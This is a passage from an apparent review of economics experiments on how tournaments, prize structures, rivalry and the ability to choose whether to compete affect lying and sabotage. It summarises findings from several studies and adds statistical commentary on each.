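With six prizes, the middling player has a strong reason to lie and the strong player has almost none, but with two prizes this is reversed. Since most groups contain more middling players than strong ones, cutting the number of prizes can reduce the total amount of cheating. The temptation that remains is mostly among the people most likely to win. A large enough prize could still tempt the middling player, but each of the two prizes would have to be more than 20 times as valuable to make lying as attractive as it was with six.

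Freeman and Gelber, in *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, tested the number of prizes with 468 people in groups of six, using paper mazes. In the first round, everyone earned 20 cents a maze. In the second, each group shared $30 in one of three ways:

- Everyone received $5, whatever their result.
- The winner took the whole $30.
- The top five received $15, $7, $5, $2 and $1.

Half of the groups saw all six first-round scores before the second round, so each member could judge their chances. The other half learned nothing about their rivals.

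In the informed groups, people misreported an average of 0.18 mazes with equal pay, 0.46 with a single prize and 0.51 with several prizes. The averages in the uninformed groups were lower but followed the same order: 0.13, 0.23 and 0.32. Freeman and Gelber conclude that misreporting peaked with several prizes. They have fairly good evidence that unequal prizes and equal pay differed in the informed groups, but the gap between one prize and several was only about 0.04 standard deviations there and could easily be chance. In the uninformed groups, the order of one prize and several reversed once they allowed for misreporting in the first round, and none of the differences was significant.

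The clearer result concerns who misreported. Freeman and Gelber divided each informed group into a better and a weaker half by first-round score, and again allowed for first-round misreporting. Relative to people with equal pay, the number of misreported mazes was:

| Informed groups | One prize | Several prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Better half | 5.8 times as high | 3.6 times as high |
| Weaker half | Half as high | 2.6 times as high |

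The reduction in the weaker half was not significant, and the accompanying increase was only marginally significant. Still, the pattern closely matches the financial incentives. Moving from second place to first was worth $30 with a single prize but only $8 with several. Moving up one place from fourth was worth $3 with several prizes and nothing with a single prize.

This is the opposite of the pattern in Barcelona, where the weak players cheated more and the strong ones did not. One likely reason is that Freeman and Gelber's weaker participants knew they had little chance of winning a single prize, while the Barcelona students lacked this information. Freeman and Gelber's weaker participants also solved fewer mazes for a single prize than for several. In addition, Freeman and Gelber measured ability in a separate round, so a strong player who chose to cheat in the tournament could not be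 misclassified as weak.

Freeman and Gelber's measure of cheating is less convincing. They had not planned to study cheating and noticed it only when they checked the first completed packets. In most cases, participants had skipped a maze and counted later ones they solved, although the instructions said those would not count. These people had often done the work they claimed, and some may have forgotten the rule. People who try harder also reach more mazes, so they have more chances to break it. Freeman and Gelber reply that nobody underreported, as some people would if the errors were random. Extra effort is also unlikely to explain the whole increase. In the informed groups, participants competing for several prizes solved about a fifth more mazes than those who received equal pay, but misreporting nearly tripled.

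### Learning what it takes to win

Leadbetter compared a winner-take-all prize with graded ones in an experiment with 65 people, who had ten minutes to solve difficult mazes. Participants competed in groups of six, where either the winner got £20 and everyone else got £5, or prizes fell by £1 a place from £10 to £5. They did the task twice, and between rounds they learned their own rank and how many mazes the winner had reported solving.

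When the instructions made it clear that nobody would check the mazes, participants in the winner-take-all tournament overstated their results by an average of 0.61 mazes in the first round, compared with 1.05 with graded prizes. In the second round, the averages rose to 1.56 with winner-take-all and 1.11 with graded prizes. Leadbetter explains the larger increase by saying that participants had seen they could lie without consequences, and the winner-take-all prize made lying more tempting.

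The feedback may also have given contestants a target, like the one in Cadsby and colleagues' study. Contestants had to guess how large a lie would win £20 in the first round, but in the second they could try to beat the previous winner's total. This information mattered less with graded prizes, because even a small lie could earn an extra pound or two. Both explanations are tentative, as the prize structure had no significant effect on cheating in either round.

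### Harming a rival

With two contestants, sabotage that takes five points from the rival helps as much as adding five to one's own score. In larger groups, sabotage is usually less effective because it weakens only one rival. A player with an even chance of beating each of five rivals has about a 3% chance of beating them all. Inflating the player's own score enough to beat each rival 65% of the time raises that chance to nearly 12%. Sabotage that gives the player a 65% chance against just one rival raises it only to 4%. A wider prize spread makes both kinds of cheating more profitable in the same proportion, while adding rivals makes score inflation more effective relative to sabotage.

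Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm studied sabotage through biased peer review, in which workers could mark down one another's output. According to Leadbetter's summary, they compared a piece rate with a tournament that added a bonus for the best worker, and ran versions with and without the opportunity for sabotage. Workers sabotaged each other to a significant extent. They also put in less effort in the tournament when sabotage was possible, apparently because they expected colleagues to undermine their results. Misreporting need not discourage effort in this way.

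In an experiment with fixed pay, Charness, Masclet and Villeval found that some people sabotage rivals even when a higher rank earns them nothing. Dato and colleagues point out that the experiment had no comparison group without information about ranks. Some participants might therefore have cheated even without this information, for example because they disliked the task.

Researchers disagree about whether people are more reluctant to harm a rival than to exaggerate their own performance. *The effects of competition on the nature of cheating behavior* (2015) reports that people under competitive pressure were much more willing to lie about their own performance than to sabotage someone else. But in a two-player tournament by Benistant and Villeval, as described by Dato and colleagues, people lied as much to lower their opponent's score as to raise their own.

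## When people can choose to compete: who enters tournaments

Most of these experiments made people compete whether they wanted to or not. Outside experiments, people usually decide whether to go into politics, professional sport or a sales job that pays by rank. If less honest people choose competition more often, real tournaments will contain more cheating than experiments with random assignment suggest. *A Perspective on Research on Dishonesty* criticises the whole field because few experimenters let participants choose their surroundings.

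Faravelli and colleagues had 119 students at the University of Queensland solve number matrices in three five-minute rounds. One round paid a piece rate of $1 per matrix. Another was a two-person tournament that paid the winner $2 per matrix and the loser nothing. In the last round, students chose which scheme to use, and those who chose the tournament competed against others who had also chosen it. Only ten of the 20 matrices on each sheet had a solution, so even the best solver could overstate their score. Students did not learn any results between rounds.

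### Lying and output without a choice

Under the piece rate, 45% of the students overstated their results, compared with 63% in the tournament. The average overstatement across all students rose from 3.29 matrices to 4.22 because more of them lied. Those who lied overstated by about seven matrices under either scheme.

These averages probably understate the effect of competing, because half of the students did the tournament first and their lying seems to have carried over to the piece rate.

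| | Lied under piece rate | Lied in tournament | Average overstatement, piece rate | Average overstatement, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate first | 36% | 58% | 1.42 | 3.05 |
| Tournament first | 55% | 68% | 5.12 | 5.37 |

Under the piece rate, students who had already competed in a tournament overstated their performance by more than three times as much as those who had not. Faravelli and colleagues suggest that once a tournament evokes a motive for lying, the motive persists after the tournament ends. Students might also have lied more in later rounds because they had grown used to unchecked reports, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since they lied less in the tournament when it came second.

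Chance is harder to rule out because the experiment had about four sessions, and everyone in a session worked under the schemes in the same order. If the tournament-first sessions happened to contain more liars, those students would have lied more under both schemes, as they did. The same problem affects the comparison of first rounds, in which 36% lied under the piece rate and 68% in the tournament. The rise from 1.42 to 3.05 matrices is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares students with themselves, although practice may have contributed to it.

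The tournament also reduced honest output, from an average of 4.47 matrices solved under the piece rate to 3.17. The drop was largest among students who never lied. In the first round, they solved 4.3 matrices under the piece rate and only 2.0 in the tournament. They may have given up because they expected their rivals to lie. Students who planned to invent a score had little reason to solve more matrices. Belot and Schröder, by contrast, found that their tournament increased honest output.

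### Separating the two effects

When people choose between a tournament and a piece rate, the difference in cheating between the two combines two effects. The competition effect is the extra lying that competing causes in a given person. The selection effect arises because the people who enter tournaments differ from those who choose the piece rate.

Suppose that 40 of 100 workers lie readily. They overstate their output by six units under a piece rate and by eight in a tournament. The other 60 report honestly under a piece rate and overstate by two units in a tournament, so competing adds two units to every worker's overstatement. Given the choice, 20 of the ready liars and 10 of the others enter the tournament.

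| Average overstatement | Piece rate | Tournament | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery decides who competes | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Workers choose | 1.7 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

The competition effect is 2.0 in both rows. The remaining 2.3 in the second row is the selection effect. Under a piece rate, the 30 entrants would have overstated by an average of 4.0, compared with 1.7 for the 70 who stayed out.

Abolishing the tournament would reduce each former contestant's overstatement by 2.0 units, not the 4.3 an employer might expect from the second row alone, because people prone to lying would still lie without the tournament. In this example, selection affects where lying happens but not the total, which would have been the same if a lottery had picked the 30 contestants. The total rises only if the tournament attracts the people whose lying increases most when they compete.

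When scrupulous people leave a competitive workplace, as some safety staff have left AI companies, average conduct there can also worsen, even if nobody who stays behaves differently.

### Who chose the tournament in Queensland

In the last round, 41 of the 119 students chose the tournament. Among students who had lied under both schemes, 40% chose it, compared with 24% of those who had lied under neither. Men chose it more than twice as often as women. In written explanations of their choices, roughly one in ten students said they planned to be dishonest, and 80% of them chose the tournament. None of the students who mentioned expecting dishonesty from others chose it.

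The two groups contained only about 43 and 33 students, so chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between 40% and 24% roughly 15% of the time. After allowing for gender, attitudes to risk and other characteristics, Faravelli and colleagues estimate that earlier lying raised the probability of choosing the tournament by a statistically significant 9 to 16 percentage points. However, they calculated their margins of error by treating each session as one cluster of related students, a method that tends to overstate precision when there are so few clusters.

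The link also depended on whether students had lied under the piece rate or only in the tournament. When the researchers treated isolated overstatements of one matrix as mistakes, students who had lied under the piece rate were still more likely to choose the tournament. Those who had lied only in the tournament behaved like honest students and mostly stayed out. Faravelli and colleagues infer that some people are moderately reluctant to lie, so they lie when they have to compete but avoid competing if they can. If so, many of the people whom competition would push into lying stay honest when they can choose whether to compete.

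Of the students who chose the tournament, 66% lied in that round, compared with 59% of those who chose the piece rate. The average overstatements were 5.6 and 4.2 matrices, respectively. Neither difference was significant in a simple comparison, but the difference in average overstatement was significant after the researchers controlled for the order of the schemes. A strong selection effect should have widened the earlier gap in overstatement, but the gap grew only from 0.9 to 1.4 matrices.

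Tournament entrants with a record of dishonesty overstated their scores by an average of 9.2 matrices, and relatively honest entrants by 1.7. Total output no longer differed between the schemes, because students who had never lied but chose to compete solved 5.0 matrices, up from 2.4 when they had no choice. There were only about eight of these students, so a slightly different group could have changed this result.

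### Liars seek out chances to lie

The evidence for selection is stronger in experiments without rivals. In the first experiment by Houdek and colleagues, 622 people in Czechia and China guessed whether die rolls would be odd or even, and earned money for each correct guess. In one version, they entered each guess before the roll. In the other, they saw the roll before reporting whether they had guessed correctly, so they could cheat. An honest player would expect five correct guesses in ten rolls.

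People who chose the version that allowed cheating reported 7.3 correct guesses, compared with 6.1 among people assigned to it by lottery. In an earlier round that everyone played, the choosers had already reported 6.6, compared with 5.4 among those who later chose the cheat-proof version. In a second experiment, a fee for entering the cheatable version deterred some people, but those who paid it cheated more. An entry barrier may therefore reduce the number of cheaters while leaving a larger share of the worst ones among those who enter.

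These people chose whether they would be able to cheat. But the Queensland students could lie just as safely under either scheme, so a dishonest student had a reason to prefer the tournament only if lying earned more there.

### A contest that did not attract liars

Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin (2016), in *Don't hate the player, hate the game*, looked for the same selection effect but did not find it. They had 196 university students add up sets of five two-digit numbers for five minutes at €0.30 per correct answer. The students learned only afterwards that they would mark their own work. By then the researchers had swapped the students' green pens for black ones, so that nobody could change an answer unnoticed. This gave the researchers a measure of ability that lying could not distort, which Schwieren and Weichselbaumer had lacked, and a measure of how much each student lied when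 not competing.

In the second part, 50 students worked for the piece rate again, 50 had to compete in pairs, and 96 chose between the two. The contest paid the winner €0.50 per reported answer and the loser €0.10.

The researchers' model shows what they expected. A student solves *a* problems and adds a lie of *l*, which gives these payoffs:

piece rate: r(a + l) − c × g(l)

contest: [r₂ + (r₁ − r₂) × F(a + l)] × (a + l) − c × g(l)

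The piece rate is r, while r₁ and r₂ are the winner's and loser's rates. F is the chance of winning with a given report. The last term is the discomfort of lying, which grows faster as the lie gets bigger, and c is higher for people who dislike lying more. Under the piece rate, the best lie satisfies r = c × g′(l). The student keeps adding false answers until the discomfort of one more equals the 30 cents it earns. Ability does not appear in this condition, so strong and weak students should lie by the same amount.

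In the contest, a false answer also raises the chance of earning the higher rate on every other answer. A student who solves 20 problems and claims 22 gains €0.60 under the piece rate. In the contest, the same lie gains her about €1.48 on average if it raises her chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The researchers therefore expected more lying in the contest, especially by weak students. They also expected able students and people with little aversion to lying to enter the contest more often.

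They were right about lying, as students in the second part overstated their scores by an average of 0.7 answers under the piece rate and 5.0 in the forced contest. In the contest, students with a low opinion of their relative ability overstated by 9.6 answers, while the more confident ones overstated by 0.9. Most of these weak students judged their standing correctly, unlike the students in Barcelona, who may not have known how weak they were. With one opponent instead of five, they could still hope to win with a large lie.

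About 40% of the students with a choice picked the contest. Contrary to their prediction, Dutcher and colleagues found no sign that students who lied in the first part were more likely to enter. The entrants were no better at arithmetic than the other students, and no more selfish when asked to divide money with a stranger.

Students' expectations about other people mattered more. Each additional false answer that students expected from contestants made them nearly five percentage points less likely to enter. Able students who stayed out expected contestants to overstate by 4.5 answers, while able students who entered expected only 1.3. The prospect of cheating seems to have deterred some of the people a contest is supposed to reward. Dutcher and colleagues conclude that contests make people behave worse but do not necessarily attract those who behave worst.

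They also report that students who chose the contest lied less than those who had to compete, perhaps because choosing made them feel responsible for their conduct. The averages were 2.4 and 5.0 false answers, but the gap could easily be due to chance, and it was only marginally significant after they adjusted for individual differences. Other research suggests that choice can have the opposite effect. *A Perspective on Research on Dishonesty* describes an experiment in which people could decide whether anyone would verify their scores, and opting out led to more dishonesty.

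### Why the two experiments disagree

Dutcher and colleagues suggest that the Queensland students lied partly out of frustration, because they had spent time on matrices with no solution and felt entitled to compensation. This could explain why so many of them lied under the piece rate, but not why the liars would then prefer a tournament.

The prizes may explain the difference between the two experiments. A student in Queensland who was confident of winning with a lie could double her rate of pay by entering the tournament, while a similarly confident student in the other experiment could increase hers by only two-thirds. The Queensland students had also competed once before choosing.

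The second experiment also had far fewer liars to study. Students solved about 19 problems in the first part and overstated that number by only 0.6 on average, which makes it hard to tell whether liars enter contests more often. After allowing for students' expectations, the researchers estimated that each false answer in the first part lowered the probability of entering by about five percentage points. The margin of error ran from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 6. The second experiment therefore does not refute the first, but it gives no support to a selection effect that was already uncertain. Both experiments provide much better evidence that competing makes people lie more.

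### Avoiding a rival who can cheat

Posadzy, Josephson and Martinsson (2017) found in *How Does Dishonesty Affect Winning and the Willingness to Compete?* that the chance to cheat did not change how many people wanted to compete, although cheating kept some of the best performers from winning. The total may have stayed the same because the chance to cheat attracted some people while the fear of being cheated deterred others.

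To tell these reactions apart, Buser and Sangi (*Willingness to Compete in Dirty Competitions*, 2025) varied who could cheat. They recruited 300 students living in the United States for an online number puzzle. Two-thirds chose between a safe $4 for finishing and a contest in which the faster of two players won $8 and the slower won nothing. In some versions, a player could sabotage the opponent by adding 30 seconds to their time, which cost the saboteur $1 if she won. In others, a loser could retaliate by halving the winner's earnings. A later round reused the players' first times and offered either a safe $1 or a contest for $2. In this round, some players could lie about their times.

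| Share who chose to compete | Sabotage | Retaliation | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can play dirty | 72% | 72% | 58% |
| Only the person choosing can | 69% | 66% | 70% |
| Both can | 64% | 58% | 54% |
| Only the opponent can | 39% | 36% | 27% |

Depending on the version of the experiment, 30–40% of participants chose sabotage or misreporting. About 20% chose retaliation, which earned them nothing. Few cheated at every opportunity. Those who could decide whether to compete had three chances to cheat that their opponents lacked. Of this group, 47% used none of these chances and 11% used all three.

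Only the chance to lie increased entry, from 58% to 70%. The option to sabotage drew in roughly as many people as it put off. Entry roughly halved when only the opponent could cheat. Expected earnings could explain much of this drop. An evenly matched player expects $4 from the contest, the same as the safe payment. If the opponent's sabotage cuts her chance of winning to 30%, she expects only $2.40. When both players could sabotage, this disadvantage largely disappeared, and entry was much closer to its usual level.

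*Fairness and Willingness to Compete* (Buser, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2025) found that people's willingness to compete depended little on how their choice affected an opponent's payoff. People may therefore avoid contests that are unfair to them much more readily than contests that are unfair to someone else.

Participants who thought opponents were likely to play dirty entered about as often as others, whereas Dutcher and colleagues had found that expecting dirty play deterred people from entering. These participants were also more likely to play dirty themselves. The results are less reliable because a programming error removed the option of answering that none of the other players would play dirty.

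### Willingness to play dirty and management posts

Buser and Sangi also used a questionnaire to measure people's willingness to play dirty, with questions such as whether almost anything is justified to win. Participants who agreed more strongly were more likely to play dirty in the experiment. The researchers then put the same questions to a representative panel of Dutch adults and compared the answers with records of the respondents' work.

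Among about 3,300 people over 25, each additional point on the willingness scale was associated with a 5.2-percentage-point higher probability of having held a supervisory post and a 2.6-point higher probability of having held a higher management post. The researchers adjusted these figures for age, gender, education and immigration background. The differences fell to 3.0 and 1.3 points when they also adjusted for general competitiveness, which suggests that part of the link comes from enjoying competition or wanting to win rather than from a readiness to cheat. People with higher scores were less likely to work in the public sector, and they earned no more than equally competitive people. They also had fewer close contacts and reported more guilt and shame.

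This correlation does not show that dirty play wins promotions. Buser and Sangi counted any management post a respondent had ever reported, so many people had probably become managers years before they answered the questions. Managing others may have made them more tolerant of hard tactics. Fierce rivalry in some industries might also produce both more managers and more cynical attitudes. Buser and Sangi also did not observe how anyone won a promotion. Other researchers could establish which came first by measuring people's attitudes before they start their careers and following them for years, but they would still have to rule out other differences between those who become managers and those who don't.

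## Why competitors lie more: a rival who can cheat, money, or the wish to win

People may lie more in a tournament because a lie often earns more there, because they expect their rival to lie, or because they want to win for its own sake. Replacing a piece rate with a tournament usually changes all three motives at once, so just comparing the two cannot separate them. A few experiments come closer by holding some of the motives fixed.

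### A rival who cannot lie

Benistant, Galeotti and Villeval (2021), in *The Distinct Impact of Information and Incentives on Cheating*, tested whether contestants lie because they fear a dishonest rival. They paired 356 people in Lyon, most of them students. In the basic version, each member of a pair privately rolled a coloured die 24 times and reported each result. Red was worth two points, yellow one and blue nothing. Each colour was equally likely, so honest totals would average 24 points out of a possible 48.

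Under the piece rate, each point was worth €0.18. In the tournament, the person with the higher total earned €0.36 a point and the other earned nothing. Some pairs saw each other's reports after every roll (continuous feedback), while others saw them only at the end (final feedback). In another version of the tournament, only one contestant could lie, because a computer rolled for the other and recorded the results. Both contestants knew this.

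| Average total reported by people who could lie | Final feedback | Continuous feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 29.3 | 32.2 |
| Tournament, both can lie | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| Tournament, rival cannot lie | 31.7 | 31.7 |

People overstated their results in every version, but clearly more in the tournament where both competitors could lie. When the rival could not lie, participants' totals were not significantly higher than under the piece rate (p = 0.282). The revised article, *Competition, Information, and the Erosion of Morals* (2022), reaches the same conclusion.

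Money explains this pattern poorly. If someone with an honest total of 24 claims 29, the lie earns 90 cents under the piece rate. Against a rival who cannot lie, it raises the chance of winning from about 50% to 89% and is worth about €5. People facing such a rival had a much stronger financial reason to lie than people on the piece rate, yet they lied by a similar amount. This fits the finding of Abeler and colleagues that higher stakes hardly change how much people lie. But only 60 people faced a rival who could not lie, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

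Benistant and colleagues conclude that most of the extra lying came from fear of losing an unfair contest. This fear could have a tactical basis, because a contestant needs a bigger lie to beat a dishonest rival. Players who faced an honest rival added about eight points on average, which would raise an honest total of 24 to 32 and give about a 98% chance of winning. But 32 would usually lose to a rival who claimed 37, the average when both players could lie.

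Competitors could also lie for a moral reason. Lying to a probable liar may feel like making the contest fair again, just as a developer might match a rival's unsafe move because it seems fair and not only to keep up. The experiment cannot separate the wish for fairness from the wish to keep up, because a rival who could lie was both harder to beat and less deserving of honesty.

Other experiments have not found that a dishonest rival matters. Dato and colleagues describe a contest from 2019 in which one player reported after the other. The second player lied about as often whether or not the first had been able to lie. A lie was worth the same amount in either case, so the second player had no tactical reason to lie more when the first could lie, but should still have done so if lying to a possible liar felt much more acceptable.

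Dannenberg and Khachatryan (2020) also found no significant difference between contests in which both players could lie and contests in which only one could. This result is harder to reconcile with the Lyon experiment, because the rivals who could not lie reported systematically lower results, which changed what a lie was worth. In the Lyon experiment, after allowing for gender, age, attitudes to risk and other characteristics, a rival's ability to lie clearly increased the number of reds people reported when feedback came at the end, but the effect was less certain when feedback was continuous.

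### Seeing what the other person reports

Continuous feedback raised the average total under the piece rate from 29.3 to 32.2 but made no significant difference in either kind of tournament. Benistant and colleagues suggest that people on the piece rate had underestimated how much others lied and lied more when they saw the reports, while people in the tournaments had expected lies from the start.

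In a test of this explanation, 102 new participants guessed before each roll what other people had reported. Before anyone received feedback, people on the piece rate underestimated the average report by 13% and contestants by only 3%. That gap was only marginally significant (p = 0.055), but the evidence was clearer for red, the highest-paying colour. People on the piece rate underestimated the share of reds by 19%, while contestants overestimated it by 4%.

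Asking the question may have encouraged lying even when nobody was competing, by making participants think about other people's lies. The average total under the piece rate was 35.0 in this second experiment, compared with 32.2 in the first. Contestants averaged 37.2, which was no longer significantly higher than the piece-rate average.

The evidence that feedback itself increased lying is weak. The p-value was 0.035, but it appears to come from a one-sided test, because the same test gave 0.494 for two groups with practically identical results, where a two-sided test would give a value close to 1. The feedback result would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold on a two-sided test. When the researchers controlled for personal characteristics, continuous feedback did not significantly increase the number of reds reported under the piece rate.

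The evidence is better that people responded to the reports they saw. In the tournament where both could lie, continuous feedback reduced the standard deviation of totals within pairs from 8.0 points to 2.9. Under the piece rate, the standard deviation fell from 5.8 to 3.7, a marginally significant change. Reports of red also became more common over time in both groups.

Feedback during the tournament may even have made the largest lies less common. When contestants learned their rival's total only at the end, 27% claimed the maximum of 48 points, compared with 10% when they could follow the score. A contestant who can see that the rival has 30 points has less need to claim 48. Benistant and colleagues also found that men lied more than women, and that men accounted for the high level of lying in the tournament with final feedback.

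### Making every lie worth the same

Dato and colleagues removed the tactical reason for lying with their die-roll contest, in which a false report was always worth 50p. Contestants reported LOW or HIGH, the higher report won, and a random draw settled ties. This gave them the following chances:

| Rival's report | Chance of winning with LOW | Chance of winning with HIGH |
|---|---|---|
| LOW | 50% | 100% |
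| HIGH | 0% | 50% |

A false HIGH turns a tie into a certain win if the rival reports LOW, and a certain loss into a tie if the rival reports HIGH. A contestant therefore has no financial reason to guess whether the rival will lie.

The researchers compared this contest with two versions that had no competitor. In the bystander version, a random draw replaced the rival's report, and a passive participant received whichever prize the player did not. Lying earned the player as much as in the contest and cost someone else as much, but the player had no rival to beat. In the solo version, the player faced the same odds and prizes, but the result affected nobody else.

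The last column below estimates how many people with a low roll lied, given that an honest group would report HIGH a third of the time.

| Version | Reported HIGH | Estimated share of low rollers who lied |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | 57.4% | 36% |
| Bystander | 49.6% | 24% |
| Solo | 53.9% | 31% |

Comparing the contest with the bystander version isolates the desire to win, since the money and the harm to another person are the same in both. The estimated lying rate was 12 percentage points higher in the contest, but the underlying difference in HIGH reports just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.073). Among people who answered every question about the rules correctly on the first try, the difference was slightly larger and significant (p = 0.046).

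In the contest, players also had to guess what their rival would report, whereas in the bystander version they knew the odds. To check whether this mattered, the researchers repeated the contest in 2024 alongside a new bystander version that used a real earlier contestant's report instead of a random draw. In this round, 61.8% of contestants and 52.6% of the bystander group reported HIGH (p = 0.040), which implies lying rates of about 43% and 29%. With both rounds combined, the p-value for the difference was 0.007.

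One weakness is that the researchers excluded people who got any question about the rules wrong twice, instead of using the exclusion rule they had registered in advance. They had not expected understanding to differ between the versions. In the first round, this removed about 12% of the bystanders but only 6% of the contestants. In the second, it removed 17% of the bystanders and 11% of the contestants. The remaining bystanders and contestants may therefore have differed in ways that random assignment would have prevented.

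### When the wish to win meets concern for the loser

Comparing the solo and bystander versions tests whether people lie less when a lie harms someone else. The estimated lying rate fell from 31% to 24% when a bystander stood to lose, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.373). Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also found a small, non-significant reduction when a lie cost another participant money. These results give only weak support to Cadsby and colleagues' suggestion that people may be reluctant to lie in a tournament because doing so takes a bonus from a fellow student.

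An employer choosing between a contest and an individual bonus would want to compare the contest with the solo version. Here the difference in HIGH reports was only 3.5 percentage points (p = 0.436). The researchers' model shows why it may be small. A person lies if their reluctance to lie, *c*, is below the following threshold:

solo: c < Δ / 2

bystander: c < (1 − φ) × Δ / 2

contest: c < (1 − φ) × (Δ + w) / 2

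Δ is the gap between the prizes, here £1. φ is the weight a person puts on someone else's gain compared with their own, and w is the value they place on winning. Everything is halved because a lie adds 50 percentage points to the chance of getting the higher prize.

Suppose someone values winning at 40p and cares about another person's gain a fifth as much as their own. In the solo version, lying gains them 50p, so they lie if their reluctance is below a threshold of 50p. The threshold falls to 40p when a bystander would lose and rises to 56p in the contest. If they cared about the other person's gain 30% as much as their own, the contest threshold would be 49p, slightly below the solo threshold. Competition can therefore increase or reduce lying, depending on whether the wish to win outweighs concern for the loser.

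In the experiment, the desire to win raised the estimated lying rate by about 12 percentage points, and harm to another person lowered it by about 7. The net increase of about 5 points was too small to detect with groups of this size. The data are compatible with contestants reporting HIGH from about 5 points less often to 12 points more often than people playing alone. So the experiment does not establish that competition increases lying when the money is the same, but it does not rule out a substantial increase.

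### Is it really the wish to win?

One other difference between the contest and the bystander version is that a rival can also lie. Contestants might feel less guilty about lying to someone who is probably doing the same. They did expect more lying, estimating that 57% of low rollers would lie, compared with the bystander group's estimate of 53%, though both estimates were too high.

Dato and colleagues offer two replies. In the 2019 sequential contest, the second player's lying did not depend on whether the first player reported high or low, which suggests that guilt does not vary much with the rival's conduct. They also asked 303 other people how socially acceptable it was to lie in each version. The ratings did not differ significantly, and disapproval was, if anything, slightly weaker in the bystander version, so a difference in social norms is an unlikely explanation. But a dislike of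 losing could produce the same result as a desire to win, and the two are hard to tell apart in a contest with only two places.

The experiment may understate how much people want to win in ordinary competition. Few people take pride in a die roll, and the contestants were anonymous strangers who learned the result up to two days later.

### Paying for a rank that pays nothing

Another way to exclude money as a motive is to pay people the same whatever their rank. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, had 585 French students turn numbers into letters for ten two-minute rounds, in groups of three that changed every round. The students earned a fixed €1 per round and could read a magazine instead of working. Those who saw how they ranked completed an average of 29 items per round, compared with 23 among those who did not.

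In some sessions, students could raise their own score after each round. In others, they could lower the scores of the other group members. Either way, each point cost 5 cents of their wage, so they lost money by improving their rank. In some of these sessions, the computer also displayed a gold medal for the best performer and a donkey hat for the worst.

| Share of students who paid | To raise their own score | To lower another's score |
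|---|---|---|
| In a given round, ranks only | 15% | 7% |
| At least once, ranks only | 35% | 35% |
| In a given round, with medals and hats | 15% | 14% |
| At least once, with medals and hats | 41% | 51% |

Without medals or hats, students who raised their own score spent 28% of that round's wage on it, and those who sabotaged others spent 20%. Introducing the medals and hats significantly increased sabotage but did not significantly increase students' spending on raising their own scores.

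The possibility of sabotage also reduced honest work. Without symbols, students who could sabotage each other completed only 25.5 items per round, even before anyone had lost points. Those who never sabotaged worked less, including in rounds when nobody had attacked them. Being grouped with schoolmates made students more likely to inflate their own scores but less likely to sabotage, which suggests that rivalry among peers can be strong without making them willing to hurt each other.

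Dato and colleagues objected that the experiment lacked a comparison group that saw no ranks, so boredom or spite might explain some of the spending. But the students mostly sabotaged the person ranked immediately above them or someone with the same score, and they bought more points for themselves when they were not in first place or had tied. This partly counters the objection, because bored or spiteful people would have had little reason to choose so carefully. Some sabotage still seemed to be revenge, since students who had just lost points sabotaged more, even though they did not know who was responsible and had moved to a new group.

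The bigger limitation for research on lying is that the rules allowed these purchases. When students bought points for themselves, the others could see that the buyers' scores had risen, so nobody had to lie. The experiment is good evidence that some people will pay for rank alone, and even harm others for it, but it isn't evidence that they will deceive anyone for it.

### Personal rivals

Most contestants in laboratory experiments are strangers, but competitors elsewhere often know each other. *Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) defines rivalry as a relationship in which a person cares more about the result because of who the opponent is. Competitors are especially likely to become rivals when they are similar and have met many times, with close results.

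The researchers first studied 2,788 matches in Italy's top football league and treated two teams from the same city as rivals. Referees gave an average of 6.0 yellow cards and 0.50 red cards in these local matches, compared with 4.3 and 0.33 in the others. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for attendance, league position, the margin of victory and how often the referee usually gave cards. But referees might be stricter in local matches, and many cards punish dangerous tackles, which break a rule but involve no deception.

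One experiment measured lying directly by having Ohio State University students advise a supposed student from another university on which of two options to choose. One option paid the adviser 80 cents and the other student 40 cents, and the second reversed the amounts. Only the adviser knew which was which, so a false recommendation could earn the adviser an extra 40 cents. When the other student supposedly attended the University of Michigan, Ohio State's traditional rival, 12 of 24 advisers lied. When the other university was Berkeley or Virginia, 5 of 41 did.

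The money was the same in both cases, and adjusting for dislike of the other university did not remove the difference. But with so few students, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The experiment also had no tournament prize, so it shows that people may bring an existing rivalry into a situation where nobody has asked them to compete.

In another experiment, 243 people imagined selling used equipment to someone they knew and wrote an opening message. In the scenario, they had a $25,000 offer from another buyer and could exaggerate it. The researchers asked some to think of a personal rival, some a competitor who was not a rival, and the rest an acquaintance.

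| Person imagined | Messages that deceived in some way | Messages that gave a false figure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rival | 47% | 16% |
| Other competitor | 25% | 15% |
| Acquaintance | 19% | 12% |

Competition alone made little difference here, as people deceived an ordinary competitor about as often as an acquaintance. They deceived personal rivals significantly more, but nearly all of the increase came from vague claims, such as describing the offer as "very good" or hinting at several buyers. They did not give rivals false figures significantly more often. An earlier version with 101 people, which described the buyer as either an old rival or a newcomer, produced the same pattern.

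Kilduff and colleagues suggest that people tie their self-worth and status to beating a rival, and so focus on winning and pay less attention to how they win. Participants' questionnaire answers fitted this account, but they gave them after writing their messages, so some may have stressed the importance of winning to justify what they had just written.

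## What winning, losing and long competition do to later conduct

Most contest experiments measure cheating while a lie can still help someone win. Winning or losing might also change how honest people are after the contest. A salesperson who wins a bonus might feel entitled to pad an expenses claim, while one who misses it might feel the company owes her something. To test this, researchers hold a contest and then give all the contestants an unrelated task in which they can lie for money.

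### Winners and the dice game

Schurr and Ritov (2016) reported in *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior* that winners cheated more than losers. In their first study, pairs of Israeli students estimated how many objects had appeared on a screen, and the winner received a pair of earbuds. The researchers had secretly picked the winners at random so that winners and losers would not differ in skill. Each student then got a new partner and shook two dice under a cup with a hole in the bottom, which let only the roller see the result. The roller took one shekel per dot from a packet of 12 shekels, and the partner got the rest.

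Honest rollers would take 7 shekels on average. The winners took 8.75 and the losers 6.35, according to Big Think. A separate group of 23 rollers who had not competed took an average of 7.13.

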